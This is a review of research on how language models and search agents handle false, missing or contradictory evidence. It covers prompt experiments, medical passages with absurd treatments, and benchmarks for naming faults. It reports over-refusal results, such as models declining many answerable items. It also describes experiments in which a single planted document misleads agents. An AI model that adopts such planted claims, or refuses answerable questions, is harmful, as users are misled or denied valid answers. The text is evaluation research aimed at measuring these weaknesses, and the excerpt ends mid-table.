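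To confirm that memory was at fault, Setiawan used Natural Questions and replaced Llama's remembered answer with the true one in the second check. The share of correct answers lost with supporting passages fell from 30.5 to 1.1 per cent, while the model still answered only about 7 per cent of the misleading questions. A deployed system can't make this replacement, because it would need the true answer in advance. The replacement helped little with degraded contexts, where the check still rejected 58.3 per cent of the answerable questions. Setiawan suspects that the separate language model misclassified some hard negatives (passages on the right topic that lack the answer) as contradictions.

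Under the instruction to abstain, models answered an average of 20.3 per cent of the misleading HotpotQA questions, compared with 62.9 per cent of those from Natural Questions. Setiawan suggests that changing one fact in a multi-hop question often breaks its connection to the other facts, creating an inconsistency that the model may detect. But in a Natural Questions passage about a cricket final, one country can replace another without contradicting the rest of the text.

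How the contexts were built suggests a simpler explanation. HotpotQA questions need two supporting passages, but the misleading context contains only an edited version of one, and the hard negatives exclude the other. Many of these contexts may therefore lack part of the evidence as well as contain a false answer. A model that declined to answer could have detected only the missing evidence, which these models do well. Including the second supporting passage unchanged would show how much of the difference comes from its absence.

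### Telling a model which source to trust

Every GRAB-RAG prompt that includes passages restricts the model to them. Lai and Huang instead varied how much authority the prompt gives the passage. They tested six models, released between December 2024 and November 2025, on FutureBench, which has 3,629 questions about news events, each with a true, a false and an insufficient passage. Of the questions, 1,827 concern events from January 2020 to April 2024, before the models' training data ended. The other 1,802 concern events from November 2024 to April 2026, after it ended.

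The Baseline prompt instructs the model to use both the passage and its own knowledge and, if they conflict, to give the answer it believes. The Verify prompt instructs it to check whether the passage is sufficient and trustworthy, and to abstain if not. Under Verify, the model must base its answer primarily on the passage, but it may use its own knowledge to detect obvious contradictions. Each cell of the table gives the percentage under Baseline, then the percentage under Verify.

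| Model | Older events: false answers adopted | Older events: right answers from true passages | Newer events: false answers adopted | Newer events: right answers from true passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.9 → 86.8 | 77.4 → 55.9 | 93.4 → 89.0 | 82.7 → 63.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8 → 86.8 | 82.9 → 65.0 | 88.8 → 76.9 | 82.0 → 62.5 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82.1 → 91.6 | 84.2 → 65.8 | 94.1 → 94.0 | 86.6 → 82.4 |
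| GPT-5.1 | 42.7 → 74.8 | 92.3 → 62.5 | 92.0 → 91.2 | 86.9 → 78.0 |
| o4-mini | 33.9 → 87.0 | 85.8 → 64.2 | 80.5 → 94.2 | 86.2 → 83.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | – | – | 71.6 → 60.9 | 71.6 → 56.0 |

On older events, asking for a check made the results worse with both true and false passages. GPT-5.1 adopted far more false answers from false passages and gave far fewer right answers from true ones. Of the 599 responses in which GPT-5.1 switched to the planted answer under Verify, 552 had been correct under Baseline. o4-mini made the same kind of switch on a question about Joe Biden's choice for health secretary in December 2020. It correctly named Xavier Becerra both without a passage and under Baseline, but under Verify it followed the false passage and answered "Julian Castro".

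When the passages were true, most of the lost answers became abstentions. One question was which caucus two members of Congress had tried to form in 2021. Under Verify, o4-mini abstained when the passage correctly named the America First Caucus, but answered "Freedom First Caucus" when the passage gave that false name. GPT-5.1 made the same pair of errors on 186 of the 958 questions it had answered correctly with both passages under Baseline.

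Some of these abstentions may have happened because the passages were unclear, since the automated checks did not test whether each true passage clearly supported its answer. If a passage did not, the model could fill the gap from memory under Baseline, but under Verify it would be following the instructions by abstaining. Unclear passages would not justify adopting the false answers, since the models knew many of the true ones. For GPT-5.1, false-answer adoption rose by 37.3 percentage points on questions it could answer without a passage, compared with 13.9 points on the others.

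Without a passage, the models answered only 1.3 to 10.0 per cent of the questions about the newer events correctly. They adopted most of the false answers even under Baseline. Verify lowered adoption for three models, hardly changed it for two and raised it for o4-mini. The reductions came almost entirely from abstention. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped giving the false answer on 247 questions, but gave the right answer on only 4 of them. It also stopped giving the right answer to many questions whose passages were true.

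To separate the check from the priority rule, Lai and Huang used the 902 most recent questions and added a Passage-first prompt, which gives the passage priority but includes no check. In all five models they tested, adoption was higher under Passage-first than under Baseline, and lower under Verify than under Passage-first, so the check seems to help a little once the passage has priority. For Llama 4 Maverick, the check more than offset the harm from the priority rule, with adoption at 90.7 per cent under Baseline, 96.7 per cent under Passage-first and 79.2 per cent under Verify. The figures for o4-mini were 82.3, 97.3 and 95.6 per cent. The prompts differ in wording too, so these comparisons don't fully isolate either instruction.

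Another prompt, Adversarial-Aware, had the opposite effect. It warns that the passage may be deliberately misleading and tells the model to trust its own knowledge if the two conflict. On older events, it lowered GPT-5.1's adoption of false answers from 42.7 to about 22 per cent and restored 546 of the 552 correct answers that Verify had displaced. Accuracy with true passages changed by less than one percentage point in every model. On the newest events, where o4-mini had little relevant knowledge, its adoption of false answers fell only from 82.3 to 75.2 per cent, and its accuracy with true passages dropped by 2.5 points.

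This approach could do more harm when facts have changed. A model trained on data that names a former prime minister might reject a correct passage about the new one. FutureBench doesn't test this well, because most of its newer questions are about events for which the models have no outdated answer.

### Other recent models

*FutureBench* includes only one version of GPT-5, but other tests also find that newer models often accept false evidence. *When RAG Fails to Equalize* (2026) counts how many answers about public companies were right without a passage but wrong with a false one. On questions about founding years, which are much like birth years, between 60 and 66 per cent of GPT-5's right answers became wrong in several groups of questions, as did 79 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4's in one group.

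*Shaping the Document, Not the Model* (2026) reports baseline results for open models that were not told which source to trust. When given a false passage, the Llama model gave the planted answer to 46 per cent of about 5,900 questions, the Mistral model to 54 per cent and the Gemma model to 42 per cent. Llama declined to answer 618 of the questions, Mistral 7 and Gemma none. FutureBench uses different facts and passages, so we can't use these rates to rank these models against the ones tested there.

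Some models give both answers and object to the passage, which is better evidence that they noticed the error. *Cited but Unused* (2026) found no such responses from models with fewer than 7 billion parameters and only one response of this kind at 7 billion, but these responses made up a quarter of the records for Qwen2.5 14B. The scoring program at first discarded them as undecided because they contained both values. The evidence for a sharp rise with size comes largely from one model, so the pattern may not hold for other families.

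### What a model can detect without other information

A model that knows nothing about Bong Joon-ho can't tell from a single fluent passage whether he was born in 1972. It can only go by how often such passages are wrong. Let that share be *r*. Answering from the passage produces a wrong answer with probability *r*, while abstaining gives up a right answer with probability 1 − *r*. Abstaining is therefore the better choice only if:

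harm of a wrong answer ÷ harm of withholding a right one > (1 − *r*) ÷ *r*

If one passage in twenty is false, the right-hand side is 19. Over 1,000 such questions, a model that always abstained would avoid 50 wrong answers and give up 950 right ones. An instruction to be careful can improve this trade-off only if it leads the model to further information.

Because of this limit, adopting a false answer does not always show poor judgement. GPT-5.1 adopted 92.0 per cent of the false answers about events after its training, but this is mostly what a sensible person would do with a single plausible report. The same is true of many misleading questions in GRAB-RAG, because the models rarely knew the answers. Indiscriminate doubt can also reduce accuracy. On newer events, Verify lowered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's adoption of false answers by 10.7 points, but it also lowered the model's accuracy with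 true passages by 15.6 points. The results on older events are stronger evidence of poor judgement, because GPT-5.1 could answer 78 per cent of those questions without a passage.

A model may have information that could help it detect a false passage even if it has never seen the answer. Lai and Huang asked how long Boko Haram's insurgency in the Nigerian state of Borno had lasted by April 2026. Without a passage, o4-mini correctly answered 17 years, presumably by counting from the year the insurgency began. Under Verify, it accepted a false passage that gave 15 years. Inconsistencies within the text can also help, such as the surname "Shula" that remained in one of Setiawan's edited passages. The identity of the source can help too, but FutureBench's passages don't name their sources.

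Adding correct evidence does not always stop a model from being misled by false evidence. *MisleadQA* (2026) gave six open models multiple-choice questions with a misleading claim that was either false, or true but about a different case from the one in the question. Both kinds led models to wrong answers on questions they otherwise got right, and the false claims did so more often. Adding the correct claim almost removed the effect of the irrelevant claims, but the false ones still misled models, especially when the false claim came first. A reader can rule out an irrelevant claim by comparing it with the question, but needs some other reason to choose between two contradictory claims about the same case. The models were relatively small, and none reasoned before answering.

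### False medical evidence

Lack of knowledge can't explain why a model would accept mustard gas as a treatment. Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, started with 203 questions that compare medical treatments. Each came with clinical trials that experts had judged sufficient to answer it. In both the question and the trials, they replaced the treatment with something else:

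- a made-up word, such as "blirbex";
- a real medical treatment, usually for a different condition;
- an everyday object, such as a bowling ball;
- a toxic or illegal substance, such as mustard gas or heroin.

For substances that are life-threatening in an overdose, the researchers added the words "toxic dose". Nine models then judged whether an outcome was higher, lower or no different with the treatment, or chose "uncertain". The models included GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both from 2025, and the older Llama 3.1 405B.

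Without the trials, the models often chose "uncertain" for the strange treatments. With the trials, they mostly drew the same conclusions as they had for the real treatments. A prompt that urged scepticism made little difference. Even with that prompt, no model's average rate of "uncertain" answers was more than 13 percentage points higher for the strange treatments than for the real ones. Neither larger models nor one trained on medical text did noticeably better.

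Some models identified the problem in their written reasoning. One questioned an article because cocaine would not be part of HIV treatment. Another suggested that "SIM card" might mean a flat, possibly absorbable material, and continued. But in some conditions, up to 80 per cent of responses about toxic substances contained no sign of doubt.

Mo and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to tell medical treatments from ordinary objects using Qwen2.5 7B's internal activity. As the model read the altered trials, the classifier labelled "toaster" as an object at first, but consistently as a treatment after about six mentions. Scattering the word through random sentences from other trials did not have this effect. The result covers only one word in one model, but it suggests that the model started with the relevant knowledge and that the passage then overrode it.

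The right answer to these questions is debatable. They ask what the supplied trials show, and a reader who takes the trials at face value would reach the same conclusion as the models. Mo and colleagues note that a healthcare provider would question this kind of evidence, though they don't claim that models should reject every improbable study. A good reply could report the result and warn that the treatment is implausible or dangerous. Such warnings were rare, even when the models could answer in their own words. In a further test, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged implausible or dangerous evidence, and its warnings were added to the prompts of two smaller models. The smaller models became slightly more cautious but still tended to follow the trials.

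Real medical errors are rarely absurd, and they may take very little text to introduce. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (2026) added one sentence to multiple-choice medical questions. The added sentence often led GPT-5.4 and two open models, gpt-oss-120b and a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1, to choose the wrong option. A sentence that simply endorsed the wrong answer misled the models more often than one that offered false evidence for it.

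## Can models say what is wrong with the evidence?

Asking a model to name the fault is a stricter test than asking it to decline, because a merely cautious model also declines many questions. "I can't answer this" is a suitable reply to the *Parasite* context whether the birth year is missing or the passages give two different years, but "the passages disagree about when Bong was born" is right only if they do disagree. A model that declines every question and always gives the same reason will name the fault correctly only when that reason applies.

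*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) searches models' written reasoning for signs that they noticed missing information. It counts only sentences that state that something is missing, and excludes hedging and general uncertainty.

### The six faults in RefusalBench

*RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) takes questions answerable from a given context and alters the question or the context to introduce one of six faults, each at three intensities. At low intensity, a careful reader can still answer, so a model that declines is oversensitive. At medium and high intensity, the model should decline and name the fault. The table gives examples from the paper's catalogue.

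| Fault | Medium intensity: decline | Low intensity: answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | What colour is the seal? (The context has a grey harbour seal and a red wax seal.) | What is the current rate for student loans? (Only an interest rate appears.) |
| Contradiction | When did the parties sign the treaty? (An archive gives 1918, a history book 1919.) | What is the capital of France? (Official records give Paris, a blog Lyon.) |
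| Missing information | Who did Apex acquire? (The context mentions only "a fintech rival".) | In which year did the law pass? (The month is missing, but the year is there.) |
| False premise | Where is Jane Smith's grave? (She is alive.) | Who is the CEO of InnoTech, the Google subsidiary? (The context names the CEO but doesn't mention Google.) |
| Wrong level of detail | What is the national speed limit? (The context gives limits for two cities.) | What was the total revenue? (The context gives two quarters and their total.) |
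| Non-factual question | Is the factory ethical? (The context gives only its emissions.) | Could the project succeed? (The context calls success very likely.) |

High-intensity items often involve a logical impossibility, such as a switch that is both on and off.

The catalogue has 176 instructions for making such changes, about ten for each combination of fault and intensity. One is to delete the clause that contains the answer, and another is to quote two credible sources with different dates. Four models (Claude 4 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and Amazon's Nova Pro) applied the instructions to questions that leading models could answer. All four then checked every item, including their own, and an item entered the benchmark only if they all approved it. This produced 1,600 items with one Wikipedia passage each, based on Natural Questions, and 1,506 items with ten passages each, based on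 GaRAGe, a dataset of more complex questions on subjects such as health, law and finance. Muhamed and colleagues can also generate new items for each round of testing. They prove that this limits the error that arises when models memorise old items.

With ten passages, the models approved an average of 91.0 per cent of their own items and 82.1 per cent of those by other models. (The paper's text attributes these averages to the single-passage set, but they match its detailed figures for the ten-passage set.) Muhamed and colleagues (2026) interpret the gap as a bias towards a model's own work, but their detailed approval rates suggest that differences in strictness between models matter at least as much. Nova Pro approved at least 99 per cent of the items from every model. Claude approved only 75.7 per cent of its own items, 80.5 per cent of DeepSeek-R1's and 38.0 per cent of Nova Pro's, so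 whether an item won unanimous approval depended mostly on Claude.

As a final check, one human expert read 180 approved items from each set. The expert passed 93.1 per cent of the single-passage items and 88.3 per cent of the ten-passage items, with the lowest pass rates for ambiguity. So some of the items that models get wrong are probably defective, but too few to explain the results.

### What the models scored

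Muhamed and colleagues tested more than 30 models in June and July 2025. They prompted each model to answer from the context alone or to reply with only a code for the fault. The prompt defined the codes and set an order of priority in case several applied. Refusal accuracy is the share of unanswerable items on which the model declined with the right code.

With one passage, Claude 4 Sonnet had the highest refusal accuracy, at 73.0 per cent. With ten passages, DeepSeek-R1 had the highest, at 47.4 per cent, while Claude 4 Sonnet fell to 36.1 per cent. The number of passages may not explain the whole drop, because the two sets also differ in their prompts, subjects and mix of faults. In the single-passage set, a model that declined every question for the same reason could score at most 18 per cent. In the ten-passage set, a third of the unanswerable items have false premises, so a model that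 always gave "false premise" as its reason would score 33 per cent. Nova Premier, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini scored lower than this, at 26 to 28 per cent.

In the single-passage set, GPT-4o answered only 4.3 per cent of the unanswerable items, but it also declined 62.8 per cent of the answerable ones. OpenAI's o4-mini answered 21.5 per cent of the unanswerable items and declined 17.8 per cent of the answerable ones. The answerable items all contain a mild fault, so these results do not show how often either model would decline an ordinary question.

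Some of the refusals are also defensible. The prompt defines a false premise as an assumption that the context contradicts or does not support. In the InnoTech question, the context doesn't support the claim that Google owns the company, so a model that applied the definition literally would decline and be marked wrong. Still, models responded to the severity of the fault, declining on average 47 percentage points more often at medium intensity than at low.

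### Detecting a fault and naming it

Muhamed and colleagues distinguish detection, which is declining to answer when a fault requires it, from categorisation, which is giving the right reason. GPT-4o detected nearly every fault in the single-passage set but gave the right reason for only 54.1 per cent of those it detected. Many models gave "missing information" as a default reason. GPT-4o was right on 98.2 per cent of the items with missing information, partly because it gave that reason so readily, but on less than 52 per cent of the items with any other fault. When asked for their confidence, the models chose the highest level for at least 73 per cent of responses, so they rarely signalled that a reason might be wrong.

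Models had the most trouble identifying the wrong level of detail, which the best model named correctly only 31.1 per cent of the time. The codes themselves may partly explain this. One item asks how many arithmetic units each core of a laptop's processor has, but the context gives only the chipset's name. The expected code is "wrong level of detail", though "missing information" seems just as accurate. The order of priority favours the expected code, but it helps only if the model treats both codes as applicable. Having the model explain the fault in its own words, such as "the passage doesn't give the number of units", would avoid the problem.

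Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) score explanations of this kind in *Abstain-R1*. One of their questions defines a number *x* and asks for *x*² + *y* without defining *y*. A model gets full credit only if it declines to answer and identifies *y* as missing. Another model, o4-mini, compares each explanation with a reference.

| Model | Declines unanswerable questions (%) | Explains correctly, when it declines (%) |
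|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.8 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 47.2 | 4.9 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 56.9 | 54.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 58.4 | 85.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 52.2 | 89.1 |

Qwen2.5 7B declined to answer almost as often as DeepSeek-R1 but hardly ever gave the correct reason. A test that counted only abstentions would have missed nearly all of this difference. When Liang and colleagues put five worked examples in the prompt, Qwen2.5 7B declined about as often as before, but the share of all unanswerable questions that it both declined and explained correctly rose from 2.3 to 36.7 per cent. It could evidently identify the missing information in many cases but did not state it without an example, so the difference between the models is not purely one of ability. DeepSeek-V3 wrote the reference explanations, which may have raised its own score.

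### Size, reasoning and training

*RefusalBench* states in its abstract that neither scale nor extended reasoning improves performance, but its results show that larger models did better in some model families. Llama 3.1 70B had about three times the refusal accuracy of the 8B version. In the OLMo 2 family, refusal accuracy rose from 5.1 per cent at 1 billion parameters to 19.3 per cent at 32 billion. In the Qwen 1.5 family, refusal accuracy stayed below 17 per cent at every size up to 72 billion, even though accuracy on answerable items rose from 13.0 to 56.1 per cent between 4 and 7 billion. Models that were better at answering were therefore not always better at identifying faults.

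The evidence on reasoning comes from one model. Muhamed and colleagues gave Claude 4 Sonnet up to 4,096 tokens to reason before it replied. Its refusal accuracy rose by less than one percentage point at 1,024 tokens and did not improve further with larger budgets, while its accuracy on answerable items fell slightly.

They also compared two ways of training OLMo 2 to follow instructions. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate example responses. In direct preference optimisation, it learns from pairs of responses, with one marked as better. Preference training improved refusal accuracy at every size, by a factor of 3.4 at 7 billion parameters. Muhamed and colleagues plausibly conclude that models can learn this skill through training. But even the best OLMo score is only slightly higher than a model would get by declining every question and always giving the same reason, so some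 of the improvement may come from declining more often.

### Newer models

*HopRefusalBench* (Xie, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested ten newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, on 889 multi-hop questions. In this test the fault is in the question, which has a false premise, has no known answer or leaves out a necessary detail. The models could search Wikipedia and were not instructed to decline. Qwen3.5 397B did best, declining for the right reason on 42.9 per cent of the questions, compared with 25.2 per cent for GPT-5.4.

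When these models did decline, they gave the right reason 84.7 to 98.4 per cent of the time, depending on the model. Comparing this with GPT-4o's 54.1 per cent on *RefusalBench* is misleading, because there were three possible causes instead of six and the models could describe them in their own words. Also, a model that disputes a false premise identifies the fault by doing so.

The newer models may also have declined only when the fault was obvious. GLM-5.1 declined 125 of the 889 questions and gave the right reason for 123 of them. GPT-4o, by contrast, declined nearly every faulty item in *RefusalBench*, including those where the reason was hard to identify. A high share of correct reasons therefore means little unless the model also declines most of the questions it should.

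### Questions that the evidence answers only in part

Suppose a student asks an admissions assistant whether an overseas degree qualifies, what English score the university requires and whether an average of 70 per cent is high enough. The assistant's reference material covers only the degree and the English score. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, Mohammadi (2026) scores each part of such a question separately. The table applies this method to a made-up response.

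| Part | Reference material | Response | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree | It qualifies | "Your degree qualifies" | Correct answer |
| English score | Most programmes require 6.5 | "You need 6.5" | Answer with an unsupported claim added |
| Average | Nothing | "70 per cent is usually enough" | Unsupported claim |

With a single label per response, this response would count as an answer, and so would a much better one that reported both covered parts accurately and declined to judge the average. Labelling the better response an abstention would not help either, because a response that declined all three parts would get the same label. Under Joren and colleagues' definition, material that covers only some of the parts is insufficient, so in a test with one label per question, the correct response would be to decline the whole question.

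*MARO* (2026), a study of question-answering systems for Korean policy reports, found a similar problem with unanswerable questions. One system usually acknowledged the gap and then offered related information. Whether that system looks careful or overconfident depends on whether the evaluator counts such a response as an abstention or an answer. Another system cleanly declined all ten unanswerable questions in each run, but also declined 18 or 19 of the 90 answerable ones.

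Mohammadi's pilot has five three-part questions about topics such as immigration and university entry. Each question comes with six versions of the reference material, which cover one part, two parts or all three. Some versions could lead a model to a false inference. For example, one states that visa applicants must pay a health surcharge and that family members have the same entitlement as the main applicant, but it doesn't state what they are entitled to. A model might conclude that healthcare is free for the whole family.

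Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B answered each of the 30 cases five times. Without an instruction to use only the reference material, Claude made unsupported claims on 71 per cent of the parts of questions that the material did not cover, and Llama did so on 90 per cent. These claims count as unsupported even if they are true. The rates fell to 0 and 6 per cent when the models were instructed, in one added sentence, to answer only from the material and to point out any part of the question it did not cover. However, Llama also withheld 7 per cent of the answers that the material did contain.

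Most of the remaining errors were answers that overstated the material. For example, a model turned "many job sites prohibit bots" into a flat "no". Such errors are hard to count. When the models had the instruction, 2 per cent of Claude's covered answers and 8 per cent of Llama's contained an added claim with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge. With the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge, the figures for the same responses were 17 and 19 per cent. Without the instruction, Claude got 10 percentage points more parts right than Llama when Haiku was the judge, but there was no clear difference when Sonnet was the judge.

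Mohammadi wrote the cases and the scoring rules and was the only person to label responses by hand, so the exact rates could change in a larger study. The pilot's rules also count a response as correct if it says nothing about a part of the question that the evidence doesn't cover. A model can therefore score well without pointing out the gap, and a student who gets two clear answers may not notice that the third is missing.

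## What changes when the model searches for the evidence itself?

A search agent is a language model that can call a search tool, read the results, and then search again or answer. With a fixed context, a model that doubts Bong Joon-ho's birth year can only answer from memory or abstain, but an agent can look for a second page. But because the agent chooses its own queries and decides when to stop, it can also go wrong in more ways. It may never find a page with the true year, accept the first page without checking it, or find both years and still answer "1972". In DeclineCraft, further rounds of search also made models less likely to abstain when the answer was missing.

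### One false document among true records

*DRNoise* (2026) tests whether agents check a false claim when they can find the records that refute it. In each of its 100 tasks, the agent has to work out the answer from a chain of records, because no true document states it. A second chain of different records leads to the same answer. One task asks for the supplier whose safety certification was valid at the end of March 2024 and whose three shipments that month all arrived on schedule. In the first chain, a directory matches suppliers' names to vendor codes, and other records give the certification dates and the scheduled and actual arrival times. The second chain leads to the same supplier, Brindle Components, through payment accounts, certification records and gate logs.

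Each agent attempts every task twice, and the only difference is that the second index contains one extra document, which states a wrong answer outright. For the supplier question, this is a short trade-press review stating that Orison Fabrication meets both conditions. The other tasks include ranking candidates, joining tables and adding up costs. Each search returns excerpts from five documents, and the agent can take up to 100 rounds.

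The table gives averages over three runs. The last column shows the share of tasks for which an agent gave the planted answer when the false document was present, counting only tasks it solved without that document.

| Model | Correct without false document (%) | Correct with it (%) | Solved tasks lost to the planted answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3 | 26.0 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7 | 1.0 | 98.1 |
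| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0 | 1.0 | 96.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7 | 15.7 | 80.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.0 | 5.7 | 61.3 |

Qwen3-32B lost the fewest points only because it had solved so few tasks to begin with. The agent software explains little of the effect, because GPT-5.4 also fell from 70 to 22 per cent in MiroFlow, an agent with a different design. Ten of the tasks have yes-or-no answers, so any wrong answer to them matches the planted one. With those ten excluded, GPT-5.4 still gave the planted answer on at least 87 per cent of the tasks it had originally solved, in the one run that *DRNoise* analyses in detail.

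These conditions are harsher than those of most real searches, because the true answer has to be pieced together from several records while the false one is stated outright. Most pages about Bong state the right birth year as plainly as a mistaken page would state the wrong one. In a further experiment, a report that stated the true answer replaced one of the two chains. GPT-5.4's accuracy with the false document present rose from 12 per cent (its score in the single run used for such comparisons) to 63 per cent, but it still gave the planted answer to 29 of the 81 tasks it had solved without the false document. The rates in the table are best read as results for questions that take real work to check, not as error rates for everyday questions.

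### Obtaining a refutation and using it

The search logs from GPT-5.4's single run show that the agent searched less when the false document was present, averaging 4.5 searches per task instead of 7.1. It retrieved every record in at least one chain for only 16 tasks, down from 45. In all 100 tasks, it retrieved both the false document and at least one true record. It switched from the correct answer to the planted one in 68 tasks, and had retrieved a complete chain in only 10 of them.

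An incomplete chain doesn't prove that the agent lacked the evidence it needed. Without the false document, GPT-5.4 solved 81 tasks while retrieving a complete chain in only 45, so it must often have combined records from both chains or managed with fewer. *DRNoise* therefore includes a close reading of three failures, chosen to illustrate different problems:

- In a question about a project's code name, the agent stopped after two searches, when the records it had seen were still compatible with both the true and the planted answer.
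- In a question about which branch met several conditions, one of them a working battery, a record showed that the planted branch's battery was under maintenance. The agent named that branch anyway.
- In another supplier question, the agent had enough records by its seventh search to identify the right supplier. It had also seen that the planted supplier's shipment, due at 11:30, arrived at 12:06. It saw the late arrival again in its ninth search and still gave the planted answer.

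A simple formula separates the first kind of failure from the other two. Call a set of true records a refutation if it rules out the planted answer. Let *r* be the probability that the agent obtains a refutation before it answers. Let δ₀ be the probability that it gives the planted answer when it has not obtained one, and δ₁ the probability that it does so when it has. The overall probability *d* of the planted answer is then:

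*d* = (1 − *r*)δ₀ + *r*δ₁

The first term covers agents that stop too early, and the second covers agents that have the refutation but fail to use it. If *r* is 0.4, δ₀ is 0.9 and δ₁ is 0.3, then *d* is 0.66. Making the agent use every refutation it finds would lower *d* to 0.54. Doubling the chance that it finds one would instead lower *d* to 0.42, even if it used refutations no better than before.

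Refuting the planted answer can take less evidence than finding the right one. A single late shipment rules out Orison Fabrication, but to settle on Brindle Components the agent also has to exclude the other suppliers. Even so, a refutation may take several searches. If it takes *m* more searches, each of which succeeds, and the agent stops with probability *s* before each one, then:

*r* = (1 − *s*)^*m*

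An agent that needs four searches to find the refutation, and has a one-in-five chance of stopping before each, finds it only 41 per cent of the time. Raising the limit on searches would not help, because the agent stops before reaching the limit. Without the false document, the same agent could have a perfect score if nothing else made it stop early.

*DRNoise* doesn't estimate these probabilities for real agents, but one experiment gives a rough idea of δ₁. When GPT-5.4 received all the records for a task directly, it solved all 100 tasks without the false document. With the false document, it solved 91 and gave the planted answer to 8. When it had to search, it gave the planted answer to 87. At least 59 of the 68 lost tasks must be among the 91 it solved when given all the records, so most of the loss seems to come from how the agent gathers evidence. The comparison is not exact, because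 records are easier to compare side by side than in excerpts collected over several searches.

### Telling the agent to verify

A general instruction to make sure that specific documents supported the answer, and to keep searching instead of stopping at the first plausible answer, raised GPT-5.4's accuracy with the false document from 12 to 28 per cent. The share of solved tasks lost to the planted answer fell from 84 to 69 per cent. Two more specific instructions raised accuracy to 67 and 64 per cent. Both warned GPT-5.4 about summaries that state an answer directly and told it to prefer the underlying records when the two conflict. These instructions nearly describe the trick in the test, so the higher scores show that GPT-5.4 can do the checking, but not that a user who didn't know what was wrong could prompt it to do so.

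Lai and Huang found that a similar general instruction often made results worse when the model had only a single passage. An agent can respond to the instruction by looking for more evidence, which may be why the instruction worked better here.

Agents that write long research reports have the same weakness. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 100 research tasks to two open agent programs, each run with three models. They added documents that supported a false conclusion and counted only reports that endorsed it as their own. No report did so without the added documents. With one added document, an average of 54.7 per cent did, and further documents made little difference. Google's Gemini Deep Research endorsed the false conclusion in 27 per cent of its reports with one added document and in 54 per cent with three.

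The models could recognise these documents as misleading when that was their only task. Zhu and colleagues kept a document only if five models with access to search had all judged it misleading, and the three models that ran the open agents were among the five. So the agents adopted conclusions that their underlying models had rejected in a separate check. The average adoption rate was 40.5 per cent when the document appeared before the research began and 85.5 per cent when it appeared just before the agent wrote its report. By then the agent has no searches left, so it is in much the same position as a model with a fixed context.

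In one of the two programs, a general instruction to corroborate important claims lowered adoption from 60–76 per cent, depending on the model, to 37–57 per cent. As in *DRNoise*, asking models to be careful reduced the problem but left much of it.

### Searching for evidence that is not there

When an index doesn't contain the answer, the agent has to decide when to stop searching. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports an experiment with BrowseComp-Plus, a set of hard questions with a fixed library of documents labelled by whether they support the answer. The experiment removed every supporting document from the index and left the irrelevant ones and the hard negatives. Six models attempted the questions both with this index and from memory alone. A question counted as solved if any of four attempts was right.

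| Model | From memory alone (%) | With search, supporting documents removed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5 | 8.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 25.5 | 2.3 |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3 | 9.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.5 | 7.0 |
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3 | 7.4 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 19.7 | 2.8 |
| **Average** | **26.1** | **6.2** |

Every model did worse with the search tool than without it. *LiveBrowseComp* suggests that this is because agents use search mainly to confirm their own guesses and lose direction when they find no confirmation. Some evidence from runs with the documents left in place supports this explanation. More than half of the agents' queries relied on information that had first appeared in the model's own reasoning, not in a search result. When a search did return supporting evidence, the four models examined used it within the next three rounds only 25 to 32 per cent of the time.

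However, the experiment doesn't show that the agents were misled, because it gave no credit for abstaining. The prompt for the memory test told models to make their best guess when uncertain, while the search prompt that most of them received discouraged unsupported speculation. An agent that searched, found nothing and declined to answer would have followed its instructions but scored lower than one that guessed correctly. Under the rule Setiawan uses in GRAB-RAG, the same response would have been counted as correct. Counting wrong answers and abstentions separately would show how much of the drop is due to caution rather than failure.

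Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) did count abstentions when they tested nine models on 1,188 questions in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*. Half of the questions had no proper answer, because they concerned something unknown, contained a false premise or left out a necessary detail. With search, average accuracy on the answerable half rose from 55.5 to 68.8 per cent, while the abstention rate on the other half fell for eight of the nine models. Most of the average fall came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, whose rate dropped from 60.8 to 27.5 per cent. Across the other eight, the rate fell by about 2.5 points on average. Search results that stated outright that an answer was unknown or a premise false made abstention more likely, so the effect of searching depends partly on what the search returns.

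The losses were larger on the multi-hop questions of HopRefusalBench, all of which contain a fault. Xie and colleagues compared each model's responses with and without search. Across the models, search overturned 20 to 67 per cent of the refusals that had been correct and corrected only 4 to 17 per cent of the responses that had been wrong. Each model ran only once with search and once without, so some of these changes may be chance variation, but chance would not explain why nine of the ten models did worse overall with search.

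The models also failed in different ways. GPT-5.4 answered the faulty question 72.7 per cent of the time and almost never used up its eight searches without responding. Qwen3.6-27B answered only 26.1 per cent of the time but ran out of searches on 54.8 per cent of the questions. A single failure rate would make the two models look more alike than they are, because running out of searches wastes time and money but doesn't give the user a false answer.

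### A search tool that reports a miss

Ordinary search tools never report that they found nothing reliable, so Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026), in *Search Engines Never Say No*, tested agents with a tool that does. They took 257 questions from Natural Questions and 300 from HotpotQA and removed the supporting articles from an index of 21 million Wikipedia passages, along with any other passage that contained the answer. Whenever an agent searched for one of these questions, the tool returned a message that it had found no reliable results and that the index might not contain the information. The researchers knew what they had removed, so the message was always justified. The agents had no warning that the tool might return it.

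The table shows how often six agents abstained with the ordinary tool and then with the message.

| Agent | Natural Questions (%) | HotpotQA (%) |
|---|---|---|
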